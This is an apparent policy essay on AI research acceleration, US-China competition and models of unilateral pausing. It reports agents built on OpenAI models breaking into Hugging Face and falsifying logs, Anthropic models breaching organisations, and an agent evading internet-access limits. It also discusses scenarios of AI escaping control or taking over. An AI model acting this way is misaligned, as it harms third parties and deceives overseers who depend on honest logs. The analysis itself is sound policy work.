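The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, with the company's permission. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Anthropic's own index of test results put the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

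METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Anthropic's automation index also suggests that AI contributed. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Claude was doing almost none of the company's research from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, so the index is weaker evidence than METR's investigation.

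Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A reader in Beijing therefore learns that AI can speed up AI research, but not how Anthropic did it.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours cites, thinks the public scores fit an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller relative to other companies' models than to its own earlier ones, so some of it may have been catching up. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's 80%, and outsiders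 can't resolve the disagreement because of the redactions.

Anthropic's own estimates have risen. In August it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. By November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, based partly on what it expected from its next models.

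None of this proves that the acceleration can sustain itself. Each new model would have to speed up research enough to bring the next one even sooner, so that two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three. So far, the published scores show a single change of pace, around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. A useful new tool could have caused that change without starting a continuing loop. METR thinks the acceleration may itself be increasing, and it could not rule out much faster progress within six months.

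OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, describes people as still central to its research. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks in writing the software that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that staff also said people had come up with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. AI that carries out people's ideas faster can greatly speed up research, but the people who choose the ideas may then become the bottleneck.

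The lag between the United States and China depends on the best American model, so one company's acceleration may not change it. By OpenAI's version of the ECI, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch AI's long-run figure of 14. If Chinese models had kept improving by 14 points a year, the difference would have added only about two months a year to the American lead. IFP, an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's data showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

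If all the leading American companies had doubled their research speed in October 2025 while Chinese companies stayed at the same speed, the measured lag would have been approaching nine months by autumn 2026, but it was about six. Either the American frontier as a whole has not sped up that much, or Chinese research has sped up too. Some of the difference could also be due to unreleased American models, which the measured lag leaves out.

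### Could a lead become permanent?

A lead would be permanent if the follower could never catch up. Self-improving AI would not guarantee this, even if the acceleration sustained itself. Suppose the speed of a country's research depended only on how good its AI was. A follower that started six months behind would speed up at each level just as the leader had, and would stay six months behind.

However, the leader could achieve much more during those six months. If two years of progress took three months, a six-month lag would equal four years of progress at the old pace. The leader would still face Branwen's challenge of using a temporary advantage to do something that holds after the follower catches up, but it would have a much more capable AI to help.

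Computing power is the most plausible way to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A follower with far fewer chips could match the leader's model and still fall further behind, because it could not run enough copies to speed up its own research as much. To extend the American lead, IFP recommends measures against distillation and tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them. But it presents these as ways to gain time and leverage, and China could eventually build its own chip industry.

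The leader could also use its AI to design better chips, factories and weapons. Designs are quick to produce, but a chip factory takes years to build, much longer than the current lag, so China would have the same AI before the factory opened. This plan works only if AI can also greatly shorten construction, or if the leader can keep widening the lag while it builds.

Sabotage by hacking, one of Branwen's options, would be faster. But China could rebuild, so the leading country would have to keep attacking a nuclear-armed state.

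At twice the old speed, none of these plans looks likely to succeed within six months. A much greater acceleration would make their chances harder to judge, and nobody knows whether one is possible. IFP points out that even full automation of AI research might only keep progress at its current rate, for instance if companies ran short of data or if gains in mathematics and programming did not carry over to messier work.

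The leader would also have to stay in control of its AI. According to 80,000 Hours, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year, and that AI would then probably take over. In that case, no country, including the United States, would have an advantage.

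## Whether one side can slow down alone

A state that leads in AI could slow down without waiting for an agreement, either because it fears its own technology or because it does not want to provoke its rival. Its lead gives it some time before the rival catches up, but how much it can slow down depends on what the rival does in the meantime.

### The lead as a supply of time

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, measured at the follower's speed. The follower keeps its pace while the leader slows to a fraction s of it. Every month, the follower then gains 1 − s months on the leader, so the lead lasts

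L / (1 − s) months.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A lead of that size lasts seven months if the leader stops completely and 14 months if it works at half the follower's speed.

| Leader's speed compared with the follower's | How long a seven-month lead lasts | Progress the leader makes meanwhile, in months at the follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
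| Full stop | 7 months | 0 |
| 50% | 14 months | 7 |
| 75% | 28 months | 21 |
| 90% | 70 months | 63 |

In every row, the leader ends up seven months behind where it would have been at the follower's speed. A seven-month lead therefore allows seven months of delay in total, which the leader can use up quickly or slowly. If the leader has been moving faster than the follower, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests it may have been, it can slow to the follower's speed without losing any of its lead.

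However, the follower may not keep its old pace. If Chinese companies depend on copying American results, they will slow down when those results stop. At 60% of their old speed, they would need almost 12 months to close a seven-month gap with a leader that had stopped. If Beijing instead saw an opportunity and raised the pace by a quarter, they would need less than six months.

### How large a lead is enough

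In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei warns that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian). He therefore wants democracies to make the lead as large as possible before they use it to slow down. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

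Qian replies that no lead will ever feel large enough. American officials judge China by much more than the capability of its models, she argues, and they often mistake its ambitions or resources for achievements. For example, people cite the fact that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States as a sign that it will win, but industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and having more power doesn't make up for the advanced chips that China lacks. People also say that China has more data, although Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web and both countries train their models on much the same Western pages. Whenever one of these worries fades, another can take its place, so "get ahead first" can always be used as an argument against slowing down.

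In principle, a lead is large enough if it covers the delay that safety work requires. If engineers needed an extra year to make a model safe, a seven-month lead would be five months too short. But nobody knows how long the work will take, so officials have no target, and Qian's prediction that they will keep asking for more seems right.

Another weakness of Amodei's plan is that tighter export controls and faster American research would enlarge the American lead but might also make China hurry. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, discusses a version of this worry. Some people argue that the United States should sell China chips to keep its own lead modest, because a very large lead would move chip-making from about fifth to first among China's national priorities. Alexander finds this too clever, since it means giving up a lead now in the hope of having one later. He cites an IFP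 calculation that the chip sales under discussion when he wrote would cut the American advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about two times.

### Safety rules cost much less than a pause

Most proposed safety rules would shrink the lead very little. Alexander examined bills that require large AI companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks. He guessed that the testing might cost $25 million per model, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more that training the next large model might cost. People at AI companies told him that the true cost, including staff and delay, might be ten times higher, or 1%. Outside audits and devices that report where chips are might add another 1%. With 2% in added costs, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one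 about 9.8 times as large.

If a 2% higher cost meant 2% slower progress, a seven-month lead would last 350 months, or 29 years. Some of the rules might even lengthen the lead, because they require companies to protect their models from theft, and location devices would make it harder to smuggle chips into China.

Alexander wrote before Amodei's essay and was not defending a pause, which would cause a much longer delay. Even so, his figures show that "slowing down" can mean very different amounts of delay. The risk that China will catch up is a serious objection to a stop lasting many months, but it matters little for a few weeks of testing each year unless the two countries are nearly level.

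### When the leader pauses and the follower races

A budget of delay sets how long the leader can slow down, but not whether it would want to while its rival keeps going. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states trying to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all economically useful thinking. Each state either races or pauses. If a state that raced wins, its AI has a 15% chance of escaping control, which is a catastrophe for both states. Pausing removes this risk from a state's own AI but slows the state down.

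A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing if W is 1. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1, since losing control of a superintelligence could be much worse than winning is good. They find four "worlds", which differ in what the two states end up doing.

The table applies their formulas, with W set to 1, to two pairs of states. One pair is evenly matched. In the other, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

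| World | What the states do | Cost of catastrophe, even pair | Cost of catastrophe, uneven pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

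In Subversion, one side slows down alone. One example is the uneven pair, with a catastrophe counted as a loss of 2. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader's chance of winning drops from 88% to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe also drops, from 15% to about 6%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.51. The follower knows that the leader will pause and races anyway, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

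In this scenario, the leader gains by being careful even though it expects the follower to exploit its caution. A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower less willing. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 98%, the follower keeps racing until the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 4.1, up from 3.6. Letting the loser share more of the benefits is a better way to get the follower to pause. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 and the odds of winning stay at their original level, the follower pauses once that harm reaches 2.2.

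These results do not rule out that a large lead can make a rival quit. In the model, racing is free apart from the risk of catastrophe, so a follower with a tiny chance of winning saves no money by quitting. In Stafford and Trager's model, research costs money, and such a follower may give up.

A state that "pauses" in this model can still build superintelligence and win, only more slowly and with full safety. The results therefore support slow, careful development more directly than they support the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues set out to defend. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and change course.

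### When a rival would follow a stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop a dangerous technology and respond to each other over time. Both advance at the same steady speed until they stop, and a company that stops cannot restart. The danger depends only on the level of the more advanced company. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits, but there is no further risk once both have stopped.

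A company in this position weighs two rates. Further progress raises its profits by some percentage a year. The hazard is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes while development continues. The company should stop as soon as

proportional gain from its own progress ≤ hazard.

Suppose progress adds 30% a year to a company's profits, however advanced its rival is. The hazard, which is the yearly chance of losing everything, starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points a year. After three years, the hazard is 15%, so another month of work adds 2.5% to profits and carries a 1.25% chance of losing everything. After six years, the hazard is 30% and both figures are 2.5%. Beyond that point, the expected loss from another month is larger than the gain, so the company stops at year 6.

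In this example, a company that stops alone at year 4 achieves little. Its rival still gains more than it risks by continuing, so it carries on to year 6 and exposes both companies to the same danger as before. But a company that stops at year 6 knows that its rival will see this, make the same comparison and stop too. They don't need a treaty, because each wants to stop if the other does.

This is encouraging only up to a point, because by the time self-interest ends the race in year 6, the companies have already run a 59% risk of disaster. Suppose each company's progress also takes 20% a year off the other's profits. Each then gains only 10% a year when both advance, and they would do best to stop together four years earlier, at year 2, after a total risk of just under 10%.

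### Slow news and doubtful rivals

The result also depends on each company seeing immediately that the other has stopped. If the news takes time, a company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the news is slow enough, both companies may race until a disaster happens, even though each would prefer a joint stop.

Suppose the companies are a year past their stopping point, the hazard stays at 35%, and they discount future profits by 15% a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the race can continue forever only if each company takes more than about five and a half years, on average, to notice that the other has stopped. If they would notice sooner, both eventually stop, but each waits for the other because it would rather stop second. This wait gets shorter as detection gets faster.

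Distrust does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company suspects the other of being "crazy", meaning that it would never stop, whatever the danger. They illustrate this with an extremely dangerous technology, whose hazard is 100% a year. If a stop takes two years to notice on average, their formulas divide trust into three zones:

- **Low trust:** If each company sees less than a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both race until disaster strikes.
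- **Medium trust:** Between 9% and 17%, rational companies may stop together at once or race forever. Neither is willing to go first.
- **High trust:** Above 17%, a company gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise keep racing. Two rational companies may still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. At 30% trust, the chance is at most 24%.

These percentages are low because the technology is so dangerous that even a small chance of stopping it justifies the risk. If the hazard is 35%, as in the earlier example, and news takes six months to arrive, a company will go first only if it sees at least about a 28% chance that its rival is rational.

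A modest improvement in monitoring can undo restraint that a large improvement would support. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, companies with about 8% trust might stop together if news of whether a rival has stopped takes three years to arrive. If it takes one year, they can't, because each does better by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will follow soon enough.

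### A leader that waits for the follower

In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never resume, which makes the decision more extreme than a real slowdown. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each company choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace below that maximum. Disaster is possible only while the best AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. If companies pause above that level, the existing AI stays risky until safety research catches up.

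Two patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves. In the racing equilibrium, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, companies that are level and not too far beyond the safe limit wait for safety to catch up, then advance with it. The hazard determines which is possible. The table uses the same profits as before (a 30% gain from a company's own progress and a 20% loss from its rival's, at full speed) and assumes the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

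| Speed of safety progress compared with top AI speed | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Pacing, but not constant racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hazard below 5% a year | 5% to 15% | Above 15% |
| 80% | Hazard below 2% a year | 2% to 6% | Above 6% |

The 5% in the first row is the extra growth that each company gets from racing. Their profits grow by 10% a year at full speed and 5% at half speed, so slowing down is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of at least 5%. The 15% is what a leader loses when it drops to half speed against a rival that never slows down. If the hazard is above 15%, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival did not. Faster safety research lowers both figures because companies then give up less growth by staying safe.

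In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is ahead stays at the safe limit while the follower advances at full speed. Once the follower catches up, both advance only as fast as safety allows. The leader has then used up its whole lead, as in Amodei's account, but the follower doesn't pull ahead because it too would lose by crossing the limit.

A leader that slows down alone takes a risk, since the follower might catch up and keep racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a leader that slows down and then has to race after all gets about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Their formulas also imply that it gets about 7% more if the follower joins it at the safe limit. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks the follower has a better than about one in six chance of cooperating. These figures apply to a small lead and one set of assumptions, but any leader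 should compare what it would lose if restraint failed with what it would gain if restraint worked.

The leader can also lose the opportunity to slow down. If AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the wait for safety becomes so long and dangerous that the leader prefers to race for as long as it can. A leader that plans to build up its lead first and slow down later could therefore pass the point where it would still choose to slow down.

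### Hidden models

Companies often have models that outsiders have not seen, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A company that promises to advance no faster than safety can secretly develop at full speed during the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts to race, the company has a lead that it will keep.

The length of the lag matters only when the hazard is in the middle range. If the hazard is too low, pacing fails even with a very short lag, and if it is high enough, pacing can survive any lag. With safety advancing at half of top AI speed, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits for the example:

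| Hazard while AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing is impossible |
| 5.5% | About 6 months |
| 6% | About 1 year |
| 10% | Almost 6 years |
| Above 15% | No limit |

Anthropic's staff used a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Secrecy that long would end pacing in this example only if the hazard was barely above 5%. The example's profits are made up, so the years in the table are not forecasts. But the pattern suggests that uncertainty about the danger is a greater obstacle to pacing than a few weeks of secrecy.

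The formula probably understates the problem in one way, because in the model a hidden AI earns nothing and poses no risk until the company deploys it. But a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and agents have escaped from test environments before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal progress.

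### Is the race a trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. People who think that one side can never safely slow down usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each state whatever the other does.

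Katzke and Futerman start from the racing states' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. An AI that powerful would give a rival good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the AI escaped control, it could defeat its owner too. And whoever commanded it would have enormous power at home, which could end democracy in the country that had won. They conclude that a state that believes the premise should prefer a world where nobody builds superintelligence to one where it wins the race.

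They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9. Inspectors would therefore not need to be certain that the rival was complying.

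This result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 12, it will race even when it is sure that its rival has stopped, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that victory would be worth less than its advocates suppose, but they cannot show that governments agree.

They also describe a case in which a state would race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider as bad as losing control. The US would then build it, although both countries would be safer if neither did. Even if a trust dilemma makes mutual restraint possible, it can still be unsafe for one state to slow down first.

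### Do both sides see the same danger?

All these models assume that the two sides agree about the size of the danger. If they don't, a sensible rival can behave like a "crazy" one. In the earlier example, the companies stop at year 6. If one of them thinks the hazard rises by only 2.5 points a year, it will continue until year 12. If the true rise is 5 points a year, there is a 93% chance of disaster in those six extra years, even though the more cautious company has stopped.

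Disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be can also create Subversion. In the uneven pair described earlier, both states pause if they put the loss from a catastrophe at 5. If the leader puts it at 5 and the follower at 2, the leader pauses and the follower races.

Alexander thinks that Chinese leaders "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence", except for Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. If they did, he argues, they would not be so relaxed about having models a year or two behind. That inference is weak, because a country short of chips may have no choice. But Chen Yixin's article of September 2026 is some evidence for a similar view. Most of the dangers Chen describes come from people and foreign governments using AI against China, and a government that fears foreign AI can conclude that it needs better AI of its own.

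Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking loss of control more seriously. They cite open letters by researchers, American opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including China, signed in 2023. But the polls and most of the letters reflect Western opinion, and in a Subversion world it is the follower's opinion that has to change.

### Companies in place of states

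Fudenberg and Koh study companies that maximise profit in both of their papers, and say only that their results may also apply to the United States and China. A government would count the deaths of its citizens as well as the end of an industry, which should make it more careful. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if companies take such losses into account. But governments may also care more than companies do about their position relative to a rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies stop later when their profits depend more on being ahead, even though the danger is the same. It is unclear which difference is larger.

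American companies also compete with each other. A company that slows down alone can delay only by the length of its lead before its closest competitor catches up. That lead may be a few weeks, and the competitor is usually another American company. The United States can use its seven-month lead to slow down only if the government or an agreement holds back all the leading companies together. Roussel and colleagues add that an American president has to think about the next election, so a policy that serves the country over ten years may be abandoned within four. A rival that expects the next president to resume the race has less reason to slow down in return.

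### Seeing what the other side is doing

One side's restraint can spread to the other only if the other can see it. Katzke and Futerman think it could, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can photograph. They also expect such a project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Inspectors could then check it without seeing many of the country's other secrets, which would avoid much of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe raised.

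In 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train the next model. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and how much heat it gives off, but not which of these jobs it is doing. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and acknowledge that even a superintelligence project would be harder to monitor if companies could spread training across many sites or use fewer chips.

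A leader's pause is harder to detect than a follower's. A follower's public models soon fall further behind if it stops, but a leader that stops releasing better models may be keeping them for itself. Chinese officials who read in April 2026 that Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview had no reason to think that American research had slowed down. Beijing would respond to a real slowdown by an American company only if the company let someone verify it and Beijing trusted the verifier.

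## What happened when one side held back

Governments have sometimes given up a weapon, or stopped testing one, before any treaty required their rivals to do the same. Four such cases suggest when a rival follows. AI companies also held back several times in 2026, though mostly for reasons that had little to do with China.

### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests and urged the United States and Britain to follow. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little by making the offer. The United States went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September. By then President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. The United States carried out 37 tests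 in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then neither country tested for almost three years.

Both sides gave up something they valued when they stopped nuclear testing, because they were still developing lighter and more powerful warheads. Seismographs and aircraft that collected radioactive dust could detect all but small underground explosions, but neither side could see the other preparing to resume. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union gave two days' notice, and it then exploded about 50 bombs in two months, including the largest ever tested. It must have been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States carried out an underground test about two weeks after the Soviet tests began but did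 not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

President Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963 by saying that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests, and none of them has tested in the atmosphere since. They left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on inspections.

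### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Another reason was that some advisers feared American research would show poorer countries that a cheap weapon of mass destruction was feasible and how to make one.

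Nixon's decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in April 1972. The treaty provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, hiding much of the work inside a civilian drug and vaccine organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

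Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was also continuing in secret. They could do little to check, because a laboratory studying a disease to make vaccines looks much like one studying it to make weapons. The United States did not restart its programme when it learned that the Soviet one had continued. It could tolerate the violation because it had never relied on these weapons.

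### Tactical nuclear weapons

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use on the battlefield or at sea. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. By mid-1992 the Americans had completed their withdrawals, and Russia had collected the Soviet tactical weapons from the other former republics.

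Most of these weapons had lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, dissolved. Both governments also feared that some would go missing as the Soviet Union broke up. Neither could count the other's warheads, which are small and easy to hide. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises, but most of the cuts lasted. Bush's initiative comes closest to what advocates of acting alone hope for, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and wanted similar cuts.

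### Anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. It gave up very little, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, could still build the missiles, and had the most satellites at risk from debris.

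Anyone with a good radar can see whether a country keeps this pledge. More than 30 other countries have made it, and in December 2022, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution supporting it. Russia and China voted against. Neither had destroyed another satellite by the end of 2024, but China had not destroyed one since 2007, well before the American pledge, so we cannot credit the pledge for this restraint.

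### Why some restraint lasted

The moratorium on nuclear tests required the greatest sacrifice and was the only one of the four to collapse. In the other cases, the United States gave up things it hardly needed, so its promise was easy to keep. But this did not ensure that the Soviet Union would give up biological weapons too, because it valued them much more than the United States did.

Treaties helped when each side could see what the other was doing. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests held because a violation would have left detectable radioactive dust in the air. The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop a secret programme. The 1991 weapons cuts lasted without inspectors, probably because neither government wanted the weapons back.

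Training the most advanced AI models has none of these advantages. It is the work the companies value most, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has stopped. A company that pauses training can also keep collecting data and designing its next model, much as Soviet engineers must have prepared their tests before September 1961. A rival would therefore have good reason to worry about a sudden restart.

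### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, safety rules for its own models, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The promise had spread to at least one Chinese company, but it did not require a company to hold back until its models reached such a limit.

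The companies then began to make exceptions for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

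The new rule holds one company, Anthropic, to the same limit that Amodei later set for democracies. Anthropic's nearest competitor may be only a few weeks behind, so the rule leaves Anthropic little room to pause, even if the best Chinese model is much further behind.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work later that year. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

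OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the events of late September.

| Company | What it held back | When | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
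| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | The three breaches |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | Announced by 25 September | An agent in training got around limits on its internet access |
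| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |

The Associated Press gave a different reason for the broad pause in September, linking it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI was responding to its own models' behaviour. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It did not ask anyone else to stop, so rivals that carried on had not refused a request to pause.

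OpenAI's competitors carried on while it held back. DeepSeek released a test version of a new model on 21 August, according to Bloomberg, while OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 the same month. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broad pause. A few companies did delay releases for safety reasons, and Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's parameters on those grounds. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

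Chinese companies do not seem to have gained much ground from the pauses. According to The Korea Times, the models that overtook Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index by September came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI). In the autumn, Chinese models were still generally about six months behind.

A two-week pause by one company could hardly have changed that lag, because its American competitors kept advancing the frontier. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run, and Hong's later test of the leading models on Epoch AI's work included GPT-6.2 Astra. We can therefore learn little from these episodes about what China would do if all American AI companies paused for several months.

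A competitor's gain can be hard to attribute to a pause. On 7 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an Anthropic model shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 was first. But Anthropic must have finished Opus 5.5 before OpenAI announced its broad pause, so the model would probably have taken first place without the pause.

### Offers meant to be matched

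Separately, some proposals called for slowing the whole industry. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published his similarly titled essay on 12 September. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he proposed that independent safety evaluators work inside AI companies, that the leading developers coordinate on safety standards, and that governments cooperate internationally. He wanted development to slow enough for safety work to keep up, but not to stop.

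Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman's pledge is the clearest case in 2026 of one AI company answering another's restraint. However, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders watch their work, which is much easier than agreeing to do less of it. Their pledges could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but neither company promised to train its models more slowly if the other did.

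When Kennedy pledged in 1963 to refrain from testing, he asked only that other countries do the same. Amodei's plan was less attractive to Beijing because he also called for tighter export controls to enlarge the American lead.

The US government did not adopt the offer either, and China has never had to respond to an American government that offered to slow down. Two days after the essay, President Trump called the warnings about AI "a hoax" in a phone call to Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, and said the United States must beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. In November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that he would oppose "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

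### China's response

The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the companies' proposals on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development that benefits everyone.

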